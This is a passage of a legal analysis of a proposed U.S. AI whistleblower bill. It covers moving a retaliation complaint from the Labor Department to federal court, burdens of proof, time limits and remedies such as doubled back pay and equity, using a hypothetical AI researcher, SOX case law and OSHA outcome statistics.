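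A whistleblower can sue under other laws while she waits for the Labor Department's decision. Richardson, a worker at the engineering firm Fluor, complained to the department under the nuclear law in October 2012 and separately sued the company in a California federal court for disability discrimination. His lawsuit stated that he would add the whistleblower claim if a year passed without a decision. When it did, Fluor objected that it had already questioned him under oath. The judge let him add the claim and gave Fluor a limited chance to question him again. An AI researcher in San Francisco could likewise sue at once under state law and add the federal claim at the end of November.

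### What counts as a final decision

The third condition is that the department has issued no final decision. A decision against the researcher does not become final on the day someone signs it. If the AI rules followed those that OSHA wrote for AMLA, she would have these periods in which to act:

| Decision against her | When it becomes final |
|---|---|
| OSHA's findings | 30 days after she receives them, if nobody objects |
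| The ALJ's decision | After 30 days if nobody petitions the ARB (14 under SOX), or when the ARB declines the petition |
| The ARB's decision | Usually after 28 days, unless the Secretary of Labor takes up the case |

Once the 180 days have passed, she can sue during any of these periods. In a 2004 Florida case, OSHA ruled late and the worker went straight to court without asking for a hearing, and the judge allowed it. The last row follows from OSHA's explanation of the AMLA rules, in which the agency treats a case as still pending before the ARB until the ARB's decision becomes final, and tells workers who sue at that stage where to send a copy of the lawsuit. Even a researcher who had lost at all three levels would apparently still have about four weeks to start again in front of a jury.

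After that, in the department's view, she can go only to a court of appeals, however late the decision came.

### Bad faith

The last condition is that the worker's bad faith did not cause the delay. Employers often allege bad faith, but the cases in the digest show that it is hard to prove. A judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a suit even though OSHA's file suggested that the worker had not fully cooperated and that settlement talks had slowed the investigation. In a case against General Electric, the worker had amended his complaints and changed the companies he was accusing. The ARB did not find this so far outside normal practice that it must have been an attempt to delay the case past 180 days. Judges and the ARB have also excused workers for missing an ALJ's order and for not asking the Secretary for updates.

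The main danger is losing the right to go to federal court through a promise made during the case. An employee of Stewart & Stevenson Services got several postponements of his hearing after conceding that they would not count toward the 180 days. When he then tried to leave for court, the ALJ called it bad faith to go back on his word, refused to let him withdraw, and decided the case against him. In a SOX case against Sempra Energy Trading, a lawyer told the ALJ that the worker would not go to court. A federal judge later held the worker to that statement, though she said she had not fully understood the waiver. The bill's ban on waivers covers contracts, agreements, policies and conditions of employment. A lawyer's statement to a judge may be none of these, so the researcher's lawyer should not give up the right to go to court in exchange for a later hearing date.

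### Leaving the department for good

The researcher moves her case to federal court by filing the lawsuit, not by announcing that she plans to sue. Under OSHA's *District court jurisdiction of retaliation complaints* (2025), the AMLA version of the rule, she then has seven days to send a stamped copy of the filing to whichever office has her case. In 2006 a Merrill Lynch employee told an ALJ that he was going to federal court and stopped answering the company's motion. He did not sue for more than a month, and the ALJ ruled against him because he had not opposed the motion. He sued the next day, which was in time because the ruling was not yet final.

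Another worker, Pittman, told an administrative law judge in 2010 that he had chosen to go to court, and the judge closed his case. He never sued, and when he asked the department to reopen the complaint in 2012, it refused.

A worker who moves a case to federal court also cannot leave part of it at the department. Fuqua had accused a speech software group and several individuals. He sued the companies in federal court but asked the ARB to keep hearing his claims against the individuals, because serving court papers on them abroad was expensive. The ARB held that the complaint could not be divided and that all of it had moved to the court. A researcher who has accused both a laboratory and a staffing firm should therefore name both in the lawsuit.

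### Starting again after a judge has ruled

David Stone was a sales director at Instrumentation Laboratory, a maker of diagnostic equipment for hospitals. He found that a superior was not properly recording or paying fees the company owed hospital purchasing groups, a liability of at least half a million dollars. He complained repeatedly, and the company dismissed him in March 2006. He filed with OSHA in June, and OSHA issued its findings 198 days later. He objected, and in September 2007 an ALJ ruled for the company without allowing him discovery or holding a hearing. The ARB agreed to review the ruling. Two months later, before his first brief was due, Stone sued in federal court.

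The trial judge thought it wasteful to litigate the same claims twice. He treated the ALJ's ruling as binding under collateral estoppel, the doctrine that stops a party from reopening an issue it has already lost, and ordered the ARB to decide the appeal within 90 days. In *Stone v. Instrumentation Laboratory Company* (2009), a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel reversed him. SOX gives the worker an action "for de novo review", which the court read as a trial of the issue "as if it had not been decided previously". The court accepted that this would duplicate work but said Congress had chosen speed over judicial economy.

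Lawyers for employers disliked the result, which Keating and Mora described in *Fourth Circuit Rules that SOX Whistleblowers May Have Two Bites* as a second bite at the apple. That objection is fair where a worker has lost after a full hearing, but Stone had lost on a motion decided on paper. In 2006, a federal judge in Louisiana had reached the opposite result in a case where an ALJ had already issued a 109-page decision. He put the lawsuit on hold and told the ARB to finish its review, and the ARB ruled against the workers.

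The U.S. Senate text of the AI bill lets a worker bring "an action against the employer at law or in equity" but omits the words "de novo review", on which the Fourth Circuit relied. A company that had won before an ALJ would argue that the ruling binds the court. The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether an ALJ's ruling can have that effect while an appeal is pending, because the SOX wording was enough to decide the case.

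I think the researcher would still get a fresh trial. An action at law is an ordinary new lawsuit, and the bill gives either side a jury, which would have little to do if the ALJ's findings were binding. The ALJ's decision also has no legal force on back pay or damages while the ARB is reviewing it. In *Astoria v. Solimino* (1991), an age discrimination case that the Fourth Circuit cited, the Supreme Court refused to let a state agency's findings bind a federal court. Congress had required workers to go to the agency first, as the AI bill does, so binding findings would have made the later lawsuit a formality. Like the bill, AMLA lacks the words "de novo," but OSHA put "de novo review" in its AMLA rule, although a federal judge would not have to follow the department's reading of a statute.

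The omission can hurt only a worker who has already lost before an administrative law judge (ALJ), since OSHA's findings do not bind a court. A researcher who thinks she may want a jury should move her case to federal court before the ALJ rules.

### Which test the jury would apply

The bill's more serious omission concerns burdens of proof. SOX, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, expressly applies AIR21's burdens to the court suit as well as to the agency complaint. The AI bill applies them to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor", and its part on court actions covers only juries and time limits. A company could argue that the contributing-factor test no longer applies once a worker moves the case from the department to court.

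AMLA has the same gap, and the department seems to have noticed it. Its rules on federal lawsuits by SOX and antitrust whistleblowers both include a paragraph applying the agency's burdens of proof to the lawsuit. The AMLA rule, issued two years after the antitrust one, omits that paragraph.

No court appears to have decided which test governs an AMLA suit. In September 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed claims by four former compliance officers of Shinhan Bank America, according to Proskauer's *Court Narrowly Interprets Whistleblower Protections Under AMLA and FIRREA* (2025). The case ended on the pleadings, so the court never had to instruct a jury on what the officers would need to prove.

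If AIR21's test does not apply, a judge would look at the bill's ban on retaliation "because of" a protected report. The Supreme Court usually reads those words to require but-for cause, the hardest of OSHA's three tests for a worker to meet, as it did for retaliation under the main federal discrimination law in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). The Third Circuit then applied the same test to False Claims Act whistleblowers in *DiFiore v. CSL Behring*. PubKGroup's *Third Circuit False Claims Act Retaliation Decision May Spur Increase* advised such workers to consider adding a claim under a defense contracting law that still uses the contributing-factor test.

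The difference would decide the weaker version of the researcher's case, in which she had poor reviews but also has her manager's message about the regulator. Suppose the jurors believe that her report played a part in her dismissal, but think it 60 percent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She would win under AIR21, because 60 percent is well short of "highly probable". A but-for test would require her to show that she would probably have kept her job if she had not made the report, and she would lose because the jurors put that chance at 40 percent. If she had good reviews and there was no sign that the company had planned to cut her job, she would probably win under either test.

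Her lawyer could reasonably answer that it would be strange for one ban on retaliation to mean two things depending on the forum, and stranger for a worker to face a harder test because the department missed its deadline. AIR21's burdens also determine when a violation has occurred, and the lawsuit is about the same violation. But the wording favors the company. Congress applied the burdens to the lawsuit in SOX, the AI bill has no such provision, and courts tend to treat such a difference as deliberate. Trevor Murray had the SOX sentence to rely on when he won at the Supreme Court. Gitau and colleagues say the AI bill includes the contributing-factor test without distinguishing between the department and the court, but under the present text the test is certain to apply only at the department.

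### Six years, three years and ten

The bill also bars the researcher from suing more than six years after the violation "or" more than three years after she knew or should have known the facts. A separate clause caps the period at ten years.

Summaries of the bill disagree on how these periods fit together. Gitau and colleagues say the worker has until the first two periods have both ended, up to ten years. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, she has until the earliest of the three dates. The two readings produce very different deadlines. In the second and third rows below, the company blacklists a worker on 3 March 2027 and hides it, so the department excuses her late complaint.

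| When the worker learns the facts | Suit barred once either period ends | Later of the two periods, capped at ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | 3 March 2030 | 3 March 2033 |
| 3 March 2032 | 3 March 2033 | 3 March 2035 |
| 3 March 2035 | 3 March 2033, before she knew | 3 March 2037 |

The literal words support the shorter limits. If an action may not be brought after six years or after three, a worker who has passed either date is too late. But on that reading no suit could be brought after year six, so the ten-year cap would have no effect. The cap matters only on the longer reading, as in the last row, where three years from discovery would otherwise run to 2038. It also begins with "Notwithstanding", which makes sense only if the other two limits could sometimes allow a suit after ten years.

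Congress has written this rule more clearly elsewhere. Section 3808 of title 31, on penalties for false claims made to the government, has the same three periods but puts "the later of" before the first two. The False Claims Act, which uses almost the same phrases as the bill, adds "whichever occurs last". A company would argue that Congress knew how to give the longer period and did not do so here.

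The bill's version comes from Dodd-Frank, which has had the ambiguous wording since 2010, and no appeals court appears to have settled it. OSHA did not settle it for AMLA either. In explaining the AMLA rules, it repeated the six-year and three-year limits, joined by "or", and did not mention the cap.

The choice of reading matters for the researcher because her case at the department could last until August 2030. On the short reading, her right to sue would expire on 3 March 2030, while her appeal was still before the ARB. She might argue that she learned the material facts later, but not after 1 June 2027, when she filed a complaint alleging retaliation. The longer reading fits the bill's structure better, but she would be unwise to rely on it and should treat 3 March 2030 as her last day to sue.

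The only time limit in SOX is 180 days from the violation, and on its face it covers lawsuits as well as complaints. No lawsuit could meet that limit, because a worker has to wait 180 days after complaining before she can sue. In *Jones v. SouthPeak*, the company argued for the two-year limit on securities fraud claims, but the Fourth Circuit applied the general four-year limit for claims under newer federal statutes. If the researcher also had a SOX claim, she would have until March 2031 to sue on it in that circuit, a year longer than the short reading gives her under the AI bill.

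### Keeping the case out of arbitration

Many companies require their staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Without a ban on such requirements, a company could often have a kick-out lawsuit sent to arbitration. In *Guyden v. Aetna* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a SOX whistleblower had to arbitrate, and Congress banned forced arbitration of SOX claims in 2010. The AI bill also includes a ban, but its odd wording leaves companies room to contest it.

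The ban protects only the rights in the bill. If the researcher also claims that the company broke her contract by withholding stock, the company may be able to send that claim to an arbitrator while the retaliation claim stays in court, leaving her with two cases to pay for. But the company has to ask promptly. LexBlog reports that Shinhan Bank America asked for arbitration only after asking the judge to dismiss its compliance officers' claims, and the judge held that it had given up the right.

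### Whether to stay or leave

If the researcher does nothing on 29 November 2027, her case will continue at the department. Her best choice depends on how far the case has progressed and what evidence she lacks.

If OSHA is still investigating, the whistleblower loses little by staying with the Labor Department. The investigator interviews her colleagues at no charge, and if the findings favor her, she gets a preliminary order requiring the company to take her back. She would probably lose that order by suing, because the department's power over the complaint ends when the lawsuit begins. She could ask the judge for an injunction to get her job back before trial, but she would have to show that she is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and judges do not usually regard lost pay as irreparable. At the department, it is the company that has to show likely success and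 irreparable harm if it wants to suspend early reinstatement.

However, OSHA has no subpoena power in these cases, so if the proof the whistleblower needs is in the managers' chat messages, another six months of investigation may produce nothing new. In court she can demand the messages at once, while an administrative law judge could order the company to produce them only after OSHA has finished.

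The parties can settle at the department or in federal court, but the department must approve any agreement made while the case is there. In a SOX case against Worldwide Energy and Manufacturing, OSHA rejected a settlement because it lacked certain language. The two sides later settled in federal court, and the worker could not then reopen the case before an ALJ. A company that wants to keep an agreement private will prefer to settle in court. The worker also gains some leverage as day 180 approaches, because the company knows she may soon be able to demand its documents.

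Cost may decide whether a worker moves her case to federal court. Legal fees in Murray's case came to $1.77 million, nearly twice his $903,300 verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). An employer that loses pays the worker's legal costs, but the worker or her lawyer has to cover them until then. When an appeals court threw out Murray's verdict, it threw out the fee award too. A researcher who cannot find a lawyer willing to wait for payment is better off before an ALJ.

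Court is not necessarily faster, either. The Shinhan officers sued in 2022, and the judge did not dismiss their case until September 2025. Stone took three years and nine months after he was fired to establish that he could begin his case in court. If the company seeks dismissal on the ground that it had "appropriately" responded to the danger, the researcher could still be arguing about that word on appeal by the time an ALJ would have heard her witnesses.

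The uncertainty over the burden of proof is another reason for some workers to stay with the Labor Department, because an ALJ would have to apply the contributing-factor test and a federal judge might not. In the weaker version of the researcher's case, where the company has a real complaint about her work, she should probably stay. In the stronger version she can win under either test, and if she can also find a lawyer, I expect her to do better in court.

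She could also use the ALJ's discovery process and then take the documents to federal court before the ALJ rules. The bill doesn't forbid this. The department would have missed its deadline long before, so the company would struggle to blame her for the delay, although the judge might disapprove. A tax lawyer at the entertainment company CKX took her SOX claim to court after a three-day hearing before an ALJ, and a federal judge in New York let it go ahead.

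### What juries have done

Workers won most of the best-known SOX trials that followed a kick-out. These wins can't be used to work out a success rate, because newspapers and the workers' lawyers publicize large verdicts, while few people hear about cases that were dismissed or quietly settled. The famous cases are more useful for learning what happened after the verdict.

In 2011, a Nevada jury found for Shawn and Lena Van Asdale, two lawyers whom the slot machine maker International Game Technology had dismissed in 2004. Their case reached a jury only because the Ninth Circuit overturned a ruling against them in 2009. In Los Angeles in 2014, a jury found for Catherine Zulfer, an accounting executive at Playboy who had refused to set aside money for bonuses that the board had not approved, and the company settled soon afterward. Andrea Jones, SouthPeak's former finance chief, won her trial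 and kept her verdict on appeal.

The other two verdicts were later set aside, at least in part. Sanford Wadler, the general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a medical equipment company near San Francisco, told its board that he suspected bribery in China. A jury found for him in 2017. Two years later the Ninth Circuit set aside the SOX part of the verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told the jurors that the federal anti-bribery statute counted as a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wadler kept most of the money because the jury had also found for him under California law.

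Murray had no such second claim to rely on when the Second Circuit threw out his verdict for the second time. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again on 24 November 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit*, 2025). In February 2026, 14 years after UBS dismissed him, the trial judge ordered a full retrial (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*, 2026).

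In both cases, the appeals court objected to the judge's instructions to the jury, even though SOX was well over a decade old by then. The first judge to try a case under the AI bill would have to explain to a jury what a "substantial and specific danger" from AI is, what an appropriate response to one would be, and which test of cause applies, with no earlier rulings on the bill to follow.

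## What a successful claimant receives

If the researcher wins on 3 March 2030, three years after her dismissal, the bill entitles her to her old job, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The total depends mostly on her stock. Before the dismissal she earned $300,000 a year in cash, and another $300,000 a year in equity vested, meaning it became hers to keep as she continued working. Her award for lost pay could be $1 million or $2.8 million.

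### What the bill lists and what it leaves out

Under the U.S. Senate text, a successful claimant can receive the same relief from the Labor Department as from a court. The list of remedies copies AMLA's, which combines Dodd-Frank's double back pay with damages for harm other than lost pay.

| | SOX | Dodd-Frank | AMLA | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay, with interest | Single | Double | Double | Double |
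| Damages for distress and similar harm | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Legal costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Punitive damages | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Reward for the report | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Damages for distress are unpredictable and can be zero. In Sanford Wadler's case against Bio-Rad, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2017) told jurors that there is no fixed standard for setting these damages and that they should use their common sense, and the jury awarded him none.

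Legal fees can be larger than the lost pay. Bio-Rad agreed after the verdict to pay $3.5 million for Wadler's lawyers, according to General Counsel News' *Bio-Rad to Pony Up $3.5m in Legal Fees for Ex-GC/Whistleblower*. The jury had put his lost pay at $2.96 million. The bill counts fees as compensatory damages, so a researcher who immediately found an equally good job should still recover her legal fees if she proves retaliation.

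A lawyer could seek punitive damages, which punish the employer rather than compensate the worker, under the last item on the bill's list, "any other appropriate remedy". The Occupational Safety and Health Act has a similarly open phrase, and some courts have allowed punitive damages under it. EHS Daily Advisor reports that a Massachusetts jury awarded $650,000 to a worker who had reported an injury, and $600,000 of that was punitive. The employer would argue that Congress chose doubling as the extra payment in the AI bill, and that argument would probably succeed.

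The bill also omits AMLA's reward program, though it copies that law's protection against retaliation. AMLA pays people whose information leads to large money-laundering penalties up to 30 percent of what the government collects, and Dodd-Frank has a similar program for securities cases. A reward would not help many AI whistleblowers anyway, because it is a share of a penalty, and there is no penalty for a danger that breaks no law.

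### Twice the lost pay

Back pay is what the worker would have earned minus what she earned elsewhere in the meantime. If the researcher made $400,000 from other work in the three years, that amount would be subtracted.

| | Cash only | Cash and equity |
|---|---|---|
| Lost over three years | $900,000 | $1,800,000 |
| After subtracting $400,000 | $500,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Doubled | $1,000,000 | $2,800,000 |
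| Interest at 7 percent | about $113,000 | about $316,000 |

Under SOX she would get the second row plus interest.

If a judge doubled her losses before subtracting the $400,000, she would get $400,000 more in either column, so $1.4 million or $3.2 million. There is some authority for that order in *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a case about false claims on the government, where the Supreme Court doubled the government's loss before subtracting what it had already recovered. But the bill doubles "back pay otherwise owed", and back pay normally means the amount left after other earnings are subtracted, so she should plan on the smaller figure that comes from subtracting first.

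The bill requires interest but doesn't set a rate. OSHA's rules for similar laws use the rate the Internal Revenue Service charges on unpaid tax, compounded daily, which was 7 percent throughout 2025. The table uses this rate on the doubled sum and assumes she lost the money evenly over the three years. A company could argue that interest runs only on the undoubled amount, which would halve the figure in the last row. In federal court the judge chooses the rate, and judges in California often start from the yield on one-year Treasury securities. At 4 percent, interest on the $1 million would be about $60,000.

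A worker who has lost no wages gains nothing from the doubling of back pay. A well-known researcher may have an offer from a rival laboratory within a week, and if it pays as much as her old job, her back pay is zero. The remedy is worth most to someone who was out of the field for years, perhaps because her old company blacklisted her.

Her new employer may also pay her partly in equity. If the judge leaves the old company's equity out of her losses, her lawyer should insist that the new company's equity stay out of her earnings.

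### Getting the job back, or front pay instead

The first remedy the bill lists is reinstatement, with the seniority the worker would have had if she had kept her job. If the company's stock plan counts years of service, credit for the three years she missed could vest $900,000 of equity, which would not need to be classified as back pay. The company would argue that seniority means rank and holiday entitlement, and the bill does not define the term.

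At a large company, a reinstated whistleblower could join a team that had nothing to do with the dispute. At a laboratory with forty people, she would work a few desks from the manager who dismissed her, alongside colleagues who had testified for the company. Her work would also depend on access to the models, and the company could obey the reinstatement order but restrict that access, leaving her with little to do. That might be new retaliation, but she would have to file a new complaint within 90 days.

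Claimants can also struggle to find other work while a case goes on. In 2017 OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager who, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, had been unable to find work in banking since the bank dismissed him in 2010.

If returning to the job is unworkable, a judge can award front pay to cover the worker's future lost earnings. The bill does not name front pay, but "any other appropriate remedy" easily covers it. Bad feeling from the lawsuit is not normally enough to show that a return is unworkable, since almost every employer that loses could point to it. The researcher would need something more, such as hostile messages from the managers she would report to, or proof that the company had closed her team.

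Front pay can be less than the total earnings a claimant expects to lose. Wadler's jurors could award future earnings only if he was reasonably certain to lose them, and had to reduce the total to its present value at a safe rate of return. They awarded him no front pay. If the researcher can show that she will earn $200,000 a year less than before for two more years, that $400,000 is worth about $377,000 on the day of judgment at a 4 percent rate.

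The bill doubles back pay but not front pay. If the judgment came two years later, the same $400,000 would be back pay, and the company would owe $800,000 for it. Delay increases what a losing company owes, but only a worker who can afford to wait benefits.

At a small laboratory where nobody trusts the claimant any more, reinstatement is probably most valuable to her in settlement talks. A company that does not want her back may pay much more than front pay to avoid reinstating her. Pressing too hard is risky, because turning down a genuine offer of her old job would normally stop her back pay from accruing.

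### Whether equity counts as back pay

The researcher's even split between cash and equity is typical of the industry. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. OpenAI pays partly in restricted stock units and partly in "profit participation units", which entitle the holder to a share of profits. The bill does not mention equity or profit shares. Gitau and colleagues think it would probably cover equity, but they worry that judges will call unvested equity speculative, and point to a recent California ruling that stock options are not wages.

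That ruling concerned Gautam Shah, who joined the mobile gaming company Skillz in 2015 for $160,000 a year plus options (rights to buy stock later at a fixed price). In late 2016 he accepted a $62,000 cut in annual pay in return for more options. In January 2018, days after he asked for a promotion, Skillz found that he had forwarded a confidential report to his personal email. It dismissed him for cause and cancelled all his options, and it went public nearly three years later.

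A jury found that the accusation against Shah was a pretext and awarded him about $11.6 million for breach of contract. The trial judge cut this to $4.4 million, and the California Court of Appeal raised it to $6.7 million in *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024). But the appeals court also held that stock options are not "wages" under the state's Labor Code, because the code defines wages as "amounts" paid for labor and, as CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not "Wages" in California* (2024) explains, an option is a contractual right to buy something. Shah therefore lost his retaliation and wrongful termination claims and could not recover punitive damages.

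The ruling on wages should not harm the researcher much, because it interprets a definition in a California statute, and a federal judge deciding what "back pay" means in a federal law does not have to follow it.

The court's method of valuing Shah's options would help a whistleblower who lost options in a private startup. Skillz's expert valued the lost options at $41,032 on the day of the dismissal, less than the cash Shah had given up to get some of them, and at $6.7 million using the prices after the IPO, once employees could sell. The court used the later prices because there had been no real market for the stock in 2018. It reasoned that using the earlier value would let a private startup take options away from dismissed workers almost for free.

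If an AI company were still private in 2030, a court would have no market price for valuing its shares. Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff at many leading laboratories can sell their stock only in sales the company organizes, and they fear that judges will find its value too uncertain to award. But each of those sales sets a price, which weakens that objection. In Shah's case, Skillz had also arranged some private sales before it went public. The court did not hold him to those prices, partly because the company never showed that a former employee could have taken part. A researcher who wants the 2030 value of her shares needs evidence, preferably from before the price rose, that she would have kept them until then.

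*Shah* leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a claimant can recover compensation that would have vested after dismissal. Shah recovered only options that had already vested when he lost his job, because his contract cancelled the rest when he left. The researcher's $900,000 would all have vested after her dismissal. However, she is claiming what she would have received had the company not broken the law, rather than what her contract gave her on the day she left. Courts calculate lost salary the same way.

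The best precedent for her is Wadler's trial, where the judge told jurors to count stock options and restricted stock units as earnings, along with wages and benefits. Bio-Rad disputed the amount, and an economist testified that Wadler's $2 million claim for lost options relied on faulty calculations, according to Law360's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc. et al*. The ABA Journal's *Former general counsel's award of nearly $8M upheld* describes the jury's $2.96 million award as covering back pay and stock compensation. The judge then doubled the whole sum under Dodd-Frank's provision for "2 times the amount of back pay", the same phrase that the AI bill uses. The appeals court overturned the doubling for a reason unrelated to stock. This trial judge's approach does not bind other courts.

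A judge who decided that equity was not back pay could still award its value once, as compensatory damages. The researcher would then get $1 million for her cash pay and $900,000 for her equity, or $1.9 million in all. So the dispute over "back pay" is mostly about whether the company pays for the equity once or twice.

Gitau and colleagues argue that a remedy covering 20 to 30 percent of the real loss is inadequate. Even the worst outcome for this researcher, double cash pay with no equity, would give her $1 million against a real loss of $1.4 million, or 71 percent. Their range fits someone whose stock has risen sharply. If her equity had quadrupled in value by 2030, she would have lost $4.1 million, and $1 million would cover 24 percent of it.

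The proposed amendment would state that doubled back pay includes "equity or equity-like compensation". This would settle most of the argument, but the amendment keeps the words "otherwise owed", so a company could say that it never owed the claimant equity that had not vested. It also sets no date for valuing the stock. Congress could fix both problems by covering any equity that would have vested before the judgment, valued on the day of the judgment or at the last price at which staff could sell. The proposal also mentions "accelerated vesting" as a form of front pay, which would give the claimant future equity at once, but the amendment does not provide for it.

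A company may threaten to take back equity that has already vested, as OpenAI did with Daniel Kokotajlo. Sayidali and colleagues want to add a sentence to the bill that expressly defines such clawbacks as retaliation. The bill already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which probably covers a clawback, but explicit wording would be clearer to a worker deciding whether to speak up.

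### What workers have actually been awarded

In 2017 a jury awarded Wadler $2.96 million for past losses and $5 million in punitive damages. Doubling the award for past losses added another $2.96 million, which brought the total to $10.92 million plus interest.

In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019), the Ninth Circuit removed the doubling of Wadler's back pay because Dodd-Frank does not cover someone who has reported only inside the company. It sent the SOX claim back and warned that a retrial must not pay him twice for the same loss. He kept $7.96 million plus interest, all under California's rule against dismissals that violate public policy. It is unclear how much Bio-Rad finally paid.

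The AI bill would have allowed the doubling, because it protects reports to a supervisor as fully as reports to a regulator. On Wadler's figures, a worker who won only under the bill would get $5.92 million, and one who also won under California law could keep the punitive damages too. But the California claim has to rest on a constitutional or statutory provision, and a researcher who reported a danger that broke no law might have difficulty finding one.

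OSHA's largest orders are even bigger, but employers can suspend payment by objecting. In September 2022 the agency ordered Wells Fargo to pay a senior manager in commercial banking more than $22 million. The order was made under SOX, so back pay was not doubled. *US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M*, the department's announcement, says the sum covered back wages, interest, lost bonuses and benefits, front pay and other damages. The bank had dismissed the manager in 2019 and later called it part of a restructuring, but investigators found that it had treated other managers in the restructuring differently. *DOL Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $22M for Retaliation Against Whistleblower* reported the bank's reply that there had been no evidentiary hearing and that it would go to an ALJ. The objection suspended payment, and it is unclear whether the manager ever received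 any of the money.

The bank had responded in the same way to the 2017 order, which came to about $5.4 million including legal fees. That was OSHA's largest order for one whistleblower at the time, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $22 Million to Wrongfully Discharged Whistleblower*. Fortune (2017) quoted a spokesman who called the order preliminary and said the bank would request a full hearing. The final outcome of that case is also unclear.

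Whistleblower Network News' *Dept. of Labor Orders Exxon to Reinstate Scientists* reports that OSHA's 2022 order entitled two ExxonMobil scientists to more than $350,000 each in back pay. Proskauer's *Third Circuit Refuses to Enforce Preliminary Reinstatement Order Issued by OSHA* explains that they lost standing to enforce the order when they moved their case from the Labor Department to federal court. Any money then had to come from the new lawsuit or a settlement.

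Most OSHA awards don't make national news. EHS Daily Advisor also reports that a childcare company had to pay $43,295 and reinstate a worker who had told health officials about a dirty kitchen, and that a Porsche dealership in Texas paid $15,000. An AI researcher's higher salary alone would make her award far larger.

### Fines and prison

A large AI company could treat even the researcher's best result, $2.8 million, as a small expense. Gitau and colleagues mention a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, and the award would be less than 0.05 percent of that. They propose also letting the Secretary of Labor fine an employer up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine per violation would be $50 million, about 18 times the researcher's award.

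The fine would go to the government, so it would deter companies without helping the worker who brought the case. The draft sets no minimum amount, and the department, which already struggles to investigate complaints on time, would have to choose to pursue each fine. The department would also impose fines after its own hearing, so employers would challenge them by claiming a right to a jury trial, an argument that succeeded against the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress could avoid that challenge by having the department ask a federal court for the fine.

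The same proposal would make retaliation a crime. A manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Because the bill is distinctive in protecting reports of danger, the longer term would apply to many of its cases. Federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime, but that law does not cover reports to Congress or reports of dangers that break no law.

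Prosecutors would have to prove intent to retaliate beyond reasonable doubt, while a worker bringing her own claim under AIR21's test does not have to prove intent. Gitau and colleagues accept that prosecutions would be rare and expect the threat of prosecution to deter more retaliation than the prosecutions themselves. That threat would apply to the people who approve a dismissal, who may pay nothing under the present bill because its definition of an employer might not include them.

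## How often complainants win, and how to read the figures

From fiscal 2018 to 2023, OSHA made merit findings in 9 of 803 SOX cases, and the worker and employer settled in another 156. The success rate was therefore about 1 percent, or 21 percent if settlements count as success. Neither rate is a good estimate of the AI researcher's chances, because many complaints failed for reasons that may not apply to her, and some of the strongest cases probably left OSHA before it ruled on them.

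### Outcomes by law

OSHA releases yearly totals for each law it enforces, and the newest on its statistics page are for fiscal 2023. The table below compares SOX and AMLA with the Taxpayer First Act, which also has a kick-out, and AIR21, which does not.

| Outcome | SOX, 2018–2023 | AMLA, 2021–2023 | Taxpayer First Act, 2019–2023 | AIR21, 2018–2023 | All laws, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | 9 (1.1%) | 0 | 4 (3.6%) | 13 (2.7%) | 23 (0.6%) |
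| Settled | 156 (19.4%) | 3 (14.3%) | 16 (14.5%) | 81 (16.7%) | 868 (23.8%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58.0%) | 11 (52.4%) | 68 (61.8%) | 330 (68.2%) | 2,154 (59.0%) |
| Kicked out | 89 (11.1%) | 0 | 10 (9.1%) | None | 42 (1.2%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10.3%) | 7 (33.3%) | 12 (10.9%) | 60 (12.4%) | 562 (15.4%) |
| Total | 803 | 21 | 110 | 484 | 3,649 |

OSHA's finding of no merit in any of 21 AMLA cases is weak evidence that complainants do worse under AMLA than under SOX. Even if OSHA found merit equally often under both laws, there would be about a 79 percent chance of no merit findings in 21 cases. An AI law would probably also bring few complaints at first, so its merit rate would mean very little for years.

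The last column is also a poor guide because 2,688 of the 3,649 cases in 2023 were complaints under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Workers who file under that law cannot move their complaints to federal court themselves, and they must meet the hardest test of causation.

These figures cover only OSHA's stage, and only the complaints it opened as cases. If OSHA dismisses a complaint and the worker later wins or settles before an ALJ, the complaint still appears in the table as dismissed. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly's study of the first SOX complaints, found that about 17 percent of workers who went on to an ALJ after losing at OSHA settled.

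### What counts as a win

The SOX rate moves a long way with the definition.

| Counted as a win | Cases in the base | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | All | 9 of 803 (1.1%) |
| Merit | Merit and dismissed | 9 of 475 (1.9%) |
| Merit or settled | All | 165 of 803 (20.5%) |
| Merit or settled | All except kick-outs | 165 of 714 (23.1%) |
| Merit or settled | All except kick-outs and withdrawals | 165 of 631 (26.1%) |

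Leaving out the kick-outs makes sense, because those workers took their cases to federal court before OSHA had finished. Withdrawals are harder to classify, because some workers give up, some discover that the law does not cover them, and some never chose to withdraw. Auditors found in 2010 that one OSHA region recorded a complaint as withdrawn when the investigator could not reach the worker, which also took away the worker's right to object. If a settlement counts as a win, the 23.1 percent figure, which keeps withdrawals in the base, is the fairest of the five.

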